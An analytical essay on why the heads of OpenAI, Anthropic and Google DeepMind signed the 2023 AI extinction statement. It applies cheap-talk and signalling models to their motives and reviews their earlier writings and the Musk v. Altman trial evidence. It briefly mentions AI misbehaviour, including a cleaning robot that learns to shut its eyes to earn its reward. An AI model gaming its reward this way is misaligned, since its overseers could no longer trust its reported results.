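# Why AI company leaders warned of catastrophe in 2023, and how much their warnings mattered

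## What the executives said in 2023 and the explanations offered

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a small nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among the signatories. All three companies were competing to build AI faster.

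Company heads rarely tell the public that their work might kill everyone, and people have argued ever since about why these three did. Some think they were sincere. Others think they wanted to advertise their products, gain influence over regulation, or encourage rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. People also disagree about how much the executives mattered, because scientists, campaigners and the sudden popularity of ChatGPT were all drawing attention to AI that year. Neither dispute settles whether AI could cause extinction, since the executives could be right or wrong about the danger whatever their motives.

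### The three companies in the spring of 2023

OpenAI was the most famous of the three. Altman, a start-up investor, had co-founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit's board. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and announced another investment in January 2023, which press reports put at about $10 billion. OpenAI's main product was ChatGPT, the chatbot it had released in November 2022. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, a stronger model that paying subscribers could use through ChatGPT.

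Amodei, a physicist by training, had been a head of research at OpenAI. He left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic as a public-benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023. On 23 May, one week before the extinction statement, it announced that it had raised $450 million from investors including Google.

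Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, which Google wholly owned and funded. DeepMind was known for research systems such as AlphaGo, which had beaten a world champion at the board game Go. Google offered AI products to the public under its own name, including Bard, a chatbot it had opened to users in March to compete with ChatGPT.

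The three men therefore stood to gain from a warning in somewhat different ways. Altman and Amodei ran young companies that depended on outside money. Hassabis ran a division of a very profitable company and had no funding round to promote, though his employer was plainly anxious to catch up with OpenAI.

The signatories listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati; Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei; Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim; and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. No leader from Meta signed, which the Center pointed out in its press release.

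### Where the sentence came from

David Krueger, a machine learning professor then at the University of Cambridge, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He also said that for most of his career researchers had treated extinction as a taboo subject and feared for their jobs if they raised it. The Center for AI Safety took the project on, collected the signatures and confirmed each one by email or personal contact.

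Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the Center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely. The sentence then went to several of the large AI laboratories, he said, where some employees signed. By the day of release, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, and the total later passed 500.

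Neither Krueger's account nor Roose's mentions the companies taking part in the drafting. The order of events, with outside experts first and the laboratories afterwards, suggests that company staff received a finished sentence, but someone at a company could have commented on a draft without either account recording it.

The role of money is less clear. The trade site Telecoms.com complained in *AI leaders publish desultory public statement addressing ‘risk of extinction’* that the Center had apparently published no details of its funders, beyond a line on its website about private contributions and an assurance that individual donors did not determine its policies. In July 2023 Elon Musk launched an AI company, xAI, which took Hendrycks on as its safety adviser. According to Time's profile *Dan Hendrycks*, he holds no equity in xAI and draws a salary of $1 a year to avoid a conflict of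 interest. The appointment is weak evidence about how the statement arose, because it came afterward and xAI's founder had not signed the statement.

Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. In the preamble on its website, the Center similarly says that people find it hard to speak about the most severe risks, and that a public list would show them how many others share the concern. This may well be true of some of the engineers and academics on the list, but it fits Altman badly because he had been publicly calling superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence since 2015. What was new for him was that his two main competitors and the field's most cited scientists endorsed the same words on the same day.

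### What the signatories did not ask for

The sentence contains no request for a pause, a law or any change in what AI companies do. The German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that it also leaves out what the risks are, how severe the signatories think they are, how anyone might reduce them and who would be responsible for doing so.

Hendrycks had left these things out on purpose, to unite people who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The range of people who signed suggests that this worked. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* includes a message from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, explaining why he signed. He wrote that the sentence sounds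 true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects the worst, which made it "a tent large enough to include me". Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed and then wrote on his blog that he had been thinking more of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war than of the word "extinction".

Signing such a text commits a person to the view that the risk deserves attention, but not to any particular probability. An executive who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could have signed as honestly as Yudkowsky did.

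Two months earlier, the same executives did not sign a far more demanding open letter. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, published it in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also wanted independent audits, more government regulation and official tracking of large concentrations of computing power. Roose counted more than 1,000 early signatories, and the number eventually passed 30,000.

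None of the three chief executives signed the letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reports that it lacked the support of executives from the major AI companies, and Roose writes that few people at the leading laboratories signed. Some business leaders did sign, including Musk, who was soon reportedly backing his own ChatGPT competitor, and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, a company known for image generation. Mostaque later signed the extinction statement as well. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most eminent academics in the field, also signed both.

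Altman said he objected to the March letter because it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, the Fortune writer David Meyer (2023) pointed out that the new letter, at 22 words, hardly contained more detail. Meyer suggested that Altman signed it because it made the technology seem more powerful and avoided any concrete step that might limit the companies' options later.

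Meyer is right that the executives gave up nothing they would have missed by signing the extinction statement in May, but that does not prove their refusal to sign the pause letter in March was in bad faith. A person can believe in a danger and still think a particular remedy useless. Bill Gates, who by then held no formal post at Microsoft, declined to sign the letter because he doubted that stopping one group of developers would solve anything, but he signed the statement. The two documents do show that the three executives were willing to warn of the danger in public but not to endorse a halt to their own work.

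### Other warnings of the same year

The extinction statement was the most prominent of several warnings the three men gave in 2023. Most of these warnings concerned catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction, though they differed in how such harm might come about.

- January: Altman told an audience of technology investors that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us".
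- 16 May: Altman told a Senate subcommittee, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and went on to recommend government licensing.
- 22 May: Altman and two OpenAI colleagues published a blog post calling for an international AI safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- 25 July: Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.
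- 24 October: Hassabis told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change.

Altman talked far more than the other two in the months before the statement. He was also the least consistent. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in November 2023, he said that he did not think humanity would go extinct and that he expected things to turn out very well. This is compatible with signing the statement in May, because a person may think extinction unlikely and still worth guarding against, but it is a markedly different message.

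### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that the executives sincerely believed AI might cause a catastrophe. On this account, they kept building it because they expected others to build it anyway and trusted themselves to be more careful. Hendrycks argued for this explanation on the day the statement appeared, when he spoke of concerns that people in the industry had long held privately.

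The suspicion that the warnings were advertising predates the extinction statement of May 2023. Warning that a technology could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which promotes the product to customers, investors and reporters. The speaker profits from this whether or not he believes the warning. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for a chief executive like Altman. When the statement came out, the Los Angeles Times quoted him in its news report, and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* took up the theme.

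Other critics thought the warnings could help the executives shape regulation in Washington and Brussels. Legislators consult the executives who raise an alarm, which lets those executives steer regulation toward distant dangers and away from the products they already sell. At the extreme this leads to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. When the statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times reported, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted on Twitter that the Center's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper cited the precedent of social media companies such as Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then taken part when legislators wrote it. Kantrowitz was speculating, and the absence of a published donor list is weak evidence of such a link.

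The remaining explanation is that the executives wanted rules that would burden their competitors more than themselves. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, and in business jargon the lasting protection it produces is a moat. The usual example is licensing, which forbids anyone to build or release certain AI systems without a government permit. OpenAI or Google could pay for the lawyers and the testing, but a start-up might not be able to, and neither might the developers of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Critics raised the point soon after Altman recommended licensing to the Senate. Two prominent researchers, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, argued it forcefully in October 2023. Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time, so LeCun's employer also had a commercial interest in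 the argument.

Merchant and Kantrowitz are early voices for their explanations, and others may well have got there before them.

The two explanations about regulation lead to different expectations, though people often merge them into the claim that "the companies want regulation because it helps them". A company that hopes to steer regulation should prefer rules that are weak, late or aimed elsewhere, while one that hopes to burden its competitors should prefer strict rules, provided it can afford them, and should not much mind some cost to itself.

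All four explanations can be true of one person. Altman might have feared catastrophe, noticed that saying so impressed investors, enjoyed the access it gave him to senators, and favoured a licensing scheme that OpenAI could comply with more easily than a start-up could. Some critics also charge that the executives knew the danger was fictional, and only that charge is incompatible with sincere belief.

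## How motives can be inferred from a public warning

An executive's warning reveals little about his beliefs if he would have said the same thing without believing it. Economists have developed this idea since the 1970s, mostly to study job applicants and companies, and it applies well to AI executives.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing just by making it, whether or not it is true. Listeners can still learn from cheap talk if the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If Sally would be miserable in a job that did not suit her, she will describe her ability honestly and the employer can believe her. But if a demanding job pays better and she wants it whether or not she can do it well, she will claim high ability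 in either case, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

Most speakers share some of their listeners' interests but not all of them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that listeners can still believe such a speaker's rough claims, but not exact ones. Suppose Sally wants the employer to think she is slightly more able than she is. If he trusted exact claims, she would always exaggerate a little, and he would learn to discount what she said. If he only pays attention to whether she says "low", "medium" or "high", claiming one level too high may get her a job she can't handle, so she tells the truth. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the listener can learn.

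An AI executive shares some of his listeners' interests but not all of them. Extinction would kill him too, so if he believes in the danger, he wants governments to guard against it. But he also gains when investors think his technology is powerful, whether or not it is dangerous. By this reasoning, listeners should put little weight on his exact figure for the chance of catastrophe, but they might learn something from a broad claim that the danger is serious.

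A public warning also reaches several audiences. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes a company that wants the agencies rating its bonds to think it is rich and the union negotiating its wages to think it is poor. Neither audience could trust what the company said in private, but a public statement may be credible because a lie that helped with one audience would hurt with the other. A second audience can also make a company less honest, since one that would tell investors the truth in private may mislead them when a potential competitor is listening.

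An extinction warning may impress investors, but it may also alarm legislators into restricting the product. An executive who gives the warning in public takes a risk that he would avoid by pitching to investors in private. The risk is small, however, if he expects legislators to ask for his advice rather than restrict him.

### Costly signals

Sometimes a speaker's words are no evidence that he is telling the truth, and he has to do something to be believed. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as its example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. An amount of education *y* costs the less able workers *y* and the more able workers *y*/2. In this example, education does not make anyone more productive.

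Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he skips education and takes the wage of 1. A more able worker who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she studies. The employer can then tell the two groups apart. This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. Below 1 everyone would study, and above 2 nobody would.

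Education works as a signal because it is harder for less able workers. If it were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. In the standard terms, given in Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007), the outcome is a separating equilibrium when different types of people send different signals and a pooling equilibrium when they all send the same one.

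An act is evidence that a warning is sincere if it would leave a believer better off and a pretender worse off. Spending money does not meet this condition by itself, since a full-page newspaper advertisement about the dangers of AI costs both the same amount. Delaying a profitable product is a better candidate. Both would lose the same revenue, but a pretender would gain only a better reputation, while a believer would also avoid a danger that he thinks threatens him and his family.

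According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, quoted in *A compilation of tech executives* (Lovely, 2024), DeepMind's founders refused to sell the company unless the buyer guaranteed that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence (AGI) they built, meaning AI that rivals humans in every area. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, balked. The founders therefore risked losing a rich buyer, which they would have had less reason to do if they did not care about the danger. This is only modest evidence of their motives, because they still sold to Google and because an outside board might also have protected their independence from the new owner.

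*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from talk that a speaker can falsify freely to claims that the listener can verify, and many statements fall somewhere in between. A person who lies may feel some guilt or lose some reputation, and Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. The three chief executives' signatures on the extinction statement were therefore some evidence, but they were close to the freely falsifiable end.

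### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate anything about the real executives. Suppose a listener thinks an executive is equally likely to be a believer, who warns because he believes in the danger, or an opportunist, who warns only because it pays. The listener then hears a warning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

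new odds = old odds × (chance that a believer gives this warning ÷ chance that an opportunist gives it)

Suppose an executive is equally likely to be a believer or an opportunist. If giving the warning would barely hurt the executive's interests, suppose 60 percent of believers and 50 percent of opportunists would give it. An executive who gives it is then a believer with odds of 1.2 to 1, or a probability of about 55 percent. If giving the warning would hurt those interests badly, suppose 30 percent of believers and 5 percent of opportunists would give it. The odds are then 6 to 1, or about 86 percent.

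In this example, believers are only half as likely to give a warning that requires a sacrifice as one that doesn't. The warning that requires a sacrifice is still much better evidence of belief, because opportunists almost never give it. Its absence is weaker evidence, since believers withhold it with probability 0.7 and opportunists with probability 0.95, which moves the odds of belief only to about 0.74 to 1. An executive who declines to sacrifice anything may still believe what he says.

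Repeating a warning that required little sacrifice does not add much evidence of sincerity either, because an executive's warnings are not independent. An opportunist who found it profitable to warn in January will probably find it profitable in May. If the warnings were independent, ten that each favored sincerity by 1.2 to 1 would together favor it by about 6 to 1, as much as one warning that required a large sacrifice.

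An executive can also be both a believer and an opportunist. The next table gives each of the three types a starting probability of one third. Under its assumptions, an executive with both motives is the most likely to give a warning that would barely reduce profits, but his interest in profit makes him hesitate to give one that would reduce them a lot.

| Why the executive would warn | Chance of a cheap warning | Probability of this type after a cheap warning | Chance of an expensive warning | Probability of this type after an expensive warning |
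|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief only | 0.6 | 30% | 0.3 | 60% |
| Profit only | 0.5 | 25% | 0.05 | 10% |
| Both | 0.9 | 45% | 0.15 | 30% |

Before any warning, the probability that the executive believes in the danger is 67 percent, and the probability that profit motivates him is also 67 percent. A warning that requires little sacrifice raises the probability of belief to 75 percent and the probability of a profit motive to 70 percent. People who think the executives are sincere and people who think they are self-interested can therefore both become slightly more confident after hearing the same warning, without either group making a mistake. A warning that requires a large sacrifice raises the probability of belief to 90 percent and lowers the probability of a profit motive to 40 percent.

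An executive with both motives may have had no single reason for warning. Either motive might have been enough to make him warn, or he might have needed both.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations imply different things about when executives would give a warning, who they would address, what they would say in private, and what they would do once standing by the warning hurt their interests.

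| Explanation | Timing | Audience | Private speech | Conduct once the warning is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Starts before there is anything to sell, and follows new evidence of danger | Anyone who could reduce the danger, including people whose alarm would hurt the company | The same worry as in public, or a greater one | Keeps warning, and accepts some delay, lost revenue or binding rules |
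| Advertising | Clusters around product launches and funding rounds | Investors, customers, recruits and reporters | Little worry, and some interest in the publicity | Drops the subject when it frightens customers |
| Steering regulation | Rises when legislators start to write rules | Legislators and officials | Lobbying to weaken rules of the kind he endorses in public | Supports rules that are weak, late or aimed at future systems, and opposes the rest |
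| Burdening competitors | Rises when cheaper competitors catch up | Legislators and officials | Lobbying for requirements that competitors cannot meet | Supports strict rules at some cost to his company, if competitors pay more |

Some of these predictions overlap. A believer and an executive who wants to burden his competitors may both support strict rules that cost their own companies money. Their positions on an exemption for small developers would help tell them apart. An executive who mainly wants to hold back start-ups should oppose it, while a believer could accept it as long as small developers could not build the most dangerous systems.

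Sincere belief is also hard to disprove from a person's conduct. An executive who expects reckless competitors to build the technology anyway may think delaying his own product would make the world less safe. He would then behave much like someone who did not care about the danger. The predictions for sincere belief in the table's last column are therefore weaker than they look.

Single episodes can mislead too. Altman gave his "lights out for all of us" warning to technology investors in January 2023. Lovely points out that when senators asked him a similar question under oath in May, he did not mention extinction. Taken alone, this suggests that the warning was advertising and that he saved his strongest language for investors. But two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a public statement that used the word "extinction", which legislators, customers and investors could all read.

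### The comparison with other technology executives

The inference depends heavily on the probability that an opportunist would give a warning that required little sacrifice, which is 0.5 in the example. Looking at other executives who stood to make money from AI gives a rough idea of the real figure. If talk of extinction was profitable, many of them should have given similar warnings.

Lovely, a freelance journalist, collected what they had said. Most of them played the danger down:

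- Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He talked instead about bringing abundance to eight billion people.
- An interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said that nothing he or others in the field would be working on in the next year was in the ballpark of existential risks.
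- Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord that kills everyone "overhyped" in 2018. In December 2023 he said that AI tools were much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it.
- Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, told a New Yorker reporter in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it.

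Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2024 that the benefits of AI would "astound us all" and did not mention extinction. Among the heads of the largest technology companies, only Musk had clearly said that AI might wipe out humanity.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake in AI, and their chief executives, who knew how to promote a product, talked about its benefits. Lovely argues that this counts against the idea that the warnings were a sales technique. It may also count against the idea that the warnings were meant to burden competitors, because a rich company like Microsoft or Amazon could afford a licence more easily than Anthropic could.

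A warning that helps a start-up may hurt an established company, which weakens the argument. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to believe in enormous future profits. Microsoft and Amazon were already profitable and had customers and regulators they did not want to frighten. When the extinction statement came out, CIO Dive reported that large companies' share prices were rising simply because they announced AI projects. These companies had little need for a more dramatic message. Microsoft also had a stake in OpenAI, so it could profit from any excitement Altman caused without Nadella saying anything alarming.

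There is some direct evidence that Zuckerberg thought such talk would be bad for business. In a passage from Metz's *Genius Makers* that Lovely quotes, Zuckerberg invites Musk to dinner to talk him out of his warnings about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world. His later dismissals are therefore weak evidence about whether warnings could be profitable for a young company with no products to protect.

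Amodei's public statements changed as Anthropic grew, which fits this objection. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. In November 2024, when an interviewer asked for his latest figure, he said he had never liked the term for such estimates and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". By then Anthropic was a much larger business and Amodei sounded more like Nadella. But he may simply have changed his mind or grown tired of the question.

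The established companies were also divided. At Microsoft, both Kevin Scott and the chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Nadella had told CBS in February 2023 that runaway AI, if it happened, would be "a real problem", and that the answer was to start with uses where people are unquestionably in charge. A reader sent Lovely that quotation, so he may have missed others. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not sign, but he said on television in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. The programme's narrator took him to be talking about disinformation and fake images.

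Scott, Horvitz and Nadella all worked for Microsoft and had much the same financial interest in AI. If the company's interest explained everything, they should have made the same choice. They didn't, so personal conviction probably made some difference, although a company might also find it useful for its scientists to sound worried while its chief executive reassures customers. Hassabis is similarly hard to reconcile with the objection about start-ups, because he heads a Google division.

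Not all the start-ups warned, either. CIO Dive found no signatories from Hugging Face, a young company that had its own reasons to dislike talk of dangerous AI because it distributes open-weight models. Mostaque, whose company Stability AI also released open-weight models, did sign.

Other companies have since shown that they can advertise powerful AI without a warning. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* names Meta and Microsoft AI alongside OpenAI as companies that have publicly said they intend to build superintelligence. That claim is as grand as any made in 2023, and an executive who only wanted to impress investors could have made it without also warning that AI might kill everyone.

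The comparison makes it hard to argue that talk of extinction was a standard sales pitch in the technology industry. It is much weaker evidence that the talk brought no benefit to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023.

### Why founders may differ from other executives

The heads of AI companies may also have warned more than Nadella or Jassy because the people who start such companies disproportionately expect AI to transform the world. In 2010 or 2015, someone who thought AI would be a modest improvement in software had little reason to devote a career to building AGI. A person who expects AI to transform the world can easily imagine it going terribly wrong. Nadella and Jassy rose through companies that sold software, books and cloud computing, so they weren't selected for strong opinions on AGI.

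This makes sincerity more likely than the even odds assumed in the example. It also makes the founders' agreement weaker evidence about the technology. A large share of people who chose to work on AI because they thought it immensely powerful will say that it is, whether or not they are right.

People can also come to believe what benefits them. An executive who repeats a profitable warning to admiring audiences for years may end up convinced by it. He has an even stronger incentive to believe that his own company will handle the danger better than its competitors would, because that belief lets him keep building AI with a clear conscience. If he has convinced himself, he isn't lying and will say the same things to his friends. Worried private messages can therefore rule out deliberate fraud, but self-interest may still have shaped what he believes.

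The best protection against this problem is evidence that the speaker held the belief before it was profitable, which is one reason people quote what Altman wrote about AI before OpenAI existed. Even that evidence is imperfect, because Altman was a start-up investor, and an investor may profit from a reputation for foresight long before he has a product.

### Why a motive does not make the claim false

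A company that sells smoke alarms profits from people's fear of fire, but the danger of fire is still real. The company's motive is a reason to look for better evidence than its advertisements, such as fire brigade records.

The same reasoning applies to Altman. If a listener became certain that Altman had warned of extinction only for money, then Altman would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real. The warning would be no evidence either way, so the listener should return to what he believed before he heard it, and not think the danger any smaller. Proof that Altman was sincere would not establish whether the danger was real either, because sincere people are often wrong.

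Arguments about the technology have to be judged separately from company leaders' motives, and so does the testimony of people with less money at stake, including academics like Bengio. People who dismiss the danger can also have interests, as LeCun did through Meta, but those interests do not show that they are wrong.

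## Sincere belief

The three chief executives had, to varying degrees, voiced the same fear before they had much to sell, as one would expect if they meant their warnings. It is harder to establish whether they still held that belief in 2023 and whether it affected how they ran their companies.

### DeepMind's founders

The oldest record is that of Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg. At the end of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg argued that a superintelligent machine would have almost absolute power and that people should prepare for it. In June 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly designed AI was to wipe out humanity soon after it reached human level, he said maybe 5 percent, maybe 50 percent,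 and that nobody had a good estimate.

DeepMind was about a year old then and had no product. Such talk evidently did not put off its investors. One of the first, Peter Thiel, was also funding the research institute that Yudkowsky had founded to study the dangers of AI.

There is less evidence about Hassabis. According to Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), he visited Musk's rocket factory soon after the two met in 2012 and told him that AI more intelligent than people could threaten humanity. Musk had thought of a colony on Mars as a refuge, but Hassabis replied, with some amusement, that a superintelligence would follow people there. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company.

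This story is second-hand, and Hassabis was talking to Musk, a wealthy man who later invested in DeepMind. If it was a sales pitch, it didn't win Musk's lasting support, because he tried to stop DeepMind's sale to Google and then helped found a competitor. Hassabis also endorsed the Asilomar principles, a list from a January 2017 conference in California. Under one of them, developers should plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact.

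### Altman in 2015

Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog in February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI existed. He was then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

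A second part soon followed, and a LessWrong user later compiled both as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. Altman thought a machine might use up resources that people needed while pursuing some other goal, without hating them, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He wanted a new American agency to monitor companies' progress and, past a certain point, require safeguards such as computers with no outside connection and third-party code reviews. He wrote that AI might solve many of humanity's problems, but that in his opinion this was "not the default case".

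Altman was less solemn at a conference in June 2015. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him as predicting there that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He added that he had just invested in a company doing AI safety research. The remark was a joke, but it shows that he could already think of AI as both a danger and a business opportunity.

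He wrote much the same in private that year. In an email of 25 May 2015, published in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, he told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". In October, according to Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

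Private messages are usually better evidence of belief than public ones, but Altman's messages to Musk were partly a pitch. Altman wanted Musk's money and fame, and Musk was already the most famous person warning about AI.

### Whether Altman borrowed Musk's fears

Musk now says the pitch was a fraud. In his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), he alleges that Altman "feigned altruism" and claimed to share Musk's well-known concerns in order to get start-up capital and recruit scientists. Musk's own dates do not fully fit this account. He says Altman first approached him, about an open letter on regulation, in early March 2015, but Altman had already published the first blog post by then.

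The gap is only days, however, and Musk's fears were already public. In October 2014 he had told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the "biggest existential threat" to humanity, and Altman used similar wording the following February. Altman also sounded calmer before Musk spoke out. His February 2014 blog post about AI mostly discussed whether AI would work. He could have noticed what Musk cared about and written something to appeal to him.

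But a book could have influenced both men. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014, and it became a bestseller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August. Altman recommended it in his blog post, where his argument about indifferent machines closely follows Bostrom's. He also thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and "especially" Dario Amodei. Musk was not among them. Altman was evidently discussing the subject with people who had studied it, which he would not have needed to do just to flatter Musk.

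Altman may well have emphasised the danger in 2015 because he knew Musk would listen, but the evidence that he invented the belief for Musk's benefit is poor. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and Altman was still warning investors of catastrophe in January 2023. If he had only been copying Musk, he could have dropped the subject when Musk left.

### Amodei's research and departure

Amodei's early record consists mostly of research. In June 2016, while at Google Brain, he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how poor design might cause AI systems to have accidents. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess and so learns to shut its eyes. *Concrete Problems* says that people can discuss such accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that these scenarios could make the discussion less precise. Someone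 who thought talk of extinction was good publicity would be unlikely to write this, but the paper is not direct evidence that Amodei feared extinction either.

He joined OpenAI the same year. In 2017 he and Legg helped write *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes how to train a system by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they prefer. The paper presents this as a step toward AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used the same approach to make ChatGPT polite and helpful, so the safety research turned out to be worth a lot of money. But nobody had a chatbot business in 2017, and Amodei could hardly have been planning for one.

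Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that he and the other founders of Anthropic fundamentally disagreed with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously and distrusted Altman for his lack of transparency. He had known Altman's views for longer than almost anyone at OpenAI, having read the drafts of the 2015 posts, so his judgement deserves some weight, though it also flatters the company he went on to found. Leaving was not much of a financial sacrifice, since investors soon backed Anthropic and its founders have become very rich.

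Anthropic's decision not to release the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, is better evidence of sincere belief. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had used the model for safety research instead because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market that Anthropic might have had.

No accident or regulator forced Anthropic to wait, and a company that cared only about growth would have had little reason to. But the sacrifice looks larger now than it did then, because hardly anyone expected a chatbot to be so popular. Anthropic might also have had commercial reasons for waiting that it did not mention.

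### What the Musk trial disclosed

Musk's case against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission and was asking for more than $130 billion, according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). The trial put on the public record private emails, a personal journal and the sworn testimony of four of OpenAI's founders: Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, the company's president.

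In the emails, the founders often seem more afraid of who would control AGI than of AGI itself. In September 2017 they were negotiating over a for-profit company in which Musk would have held 51.2 percent of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11 percent each. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the purpose of OpenAI was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They feared that either Hassabis or Musk might create one. People who thought AGI was only a marketing term would not have argued like this in private. But a dictatorship is a different danger from extinction, and the founders were also arguing about their own shares and titles.

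Field reports that in the same message, Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how AGI was connected to his political goals and why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed. Because two people who worked with him every day could not tell what he wanted, outsiders should not be too confident that they can.

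In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it became a benefit corporation a few months later. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls this the most damaging evidence against the company. But the entry is evidence about whether the founders were honest with Musk about money, not about whether they thought AI was dangerous.

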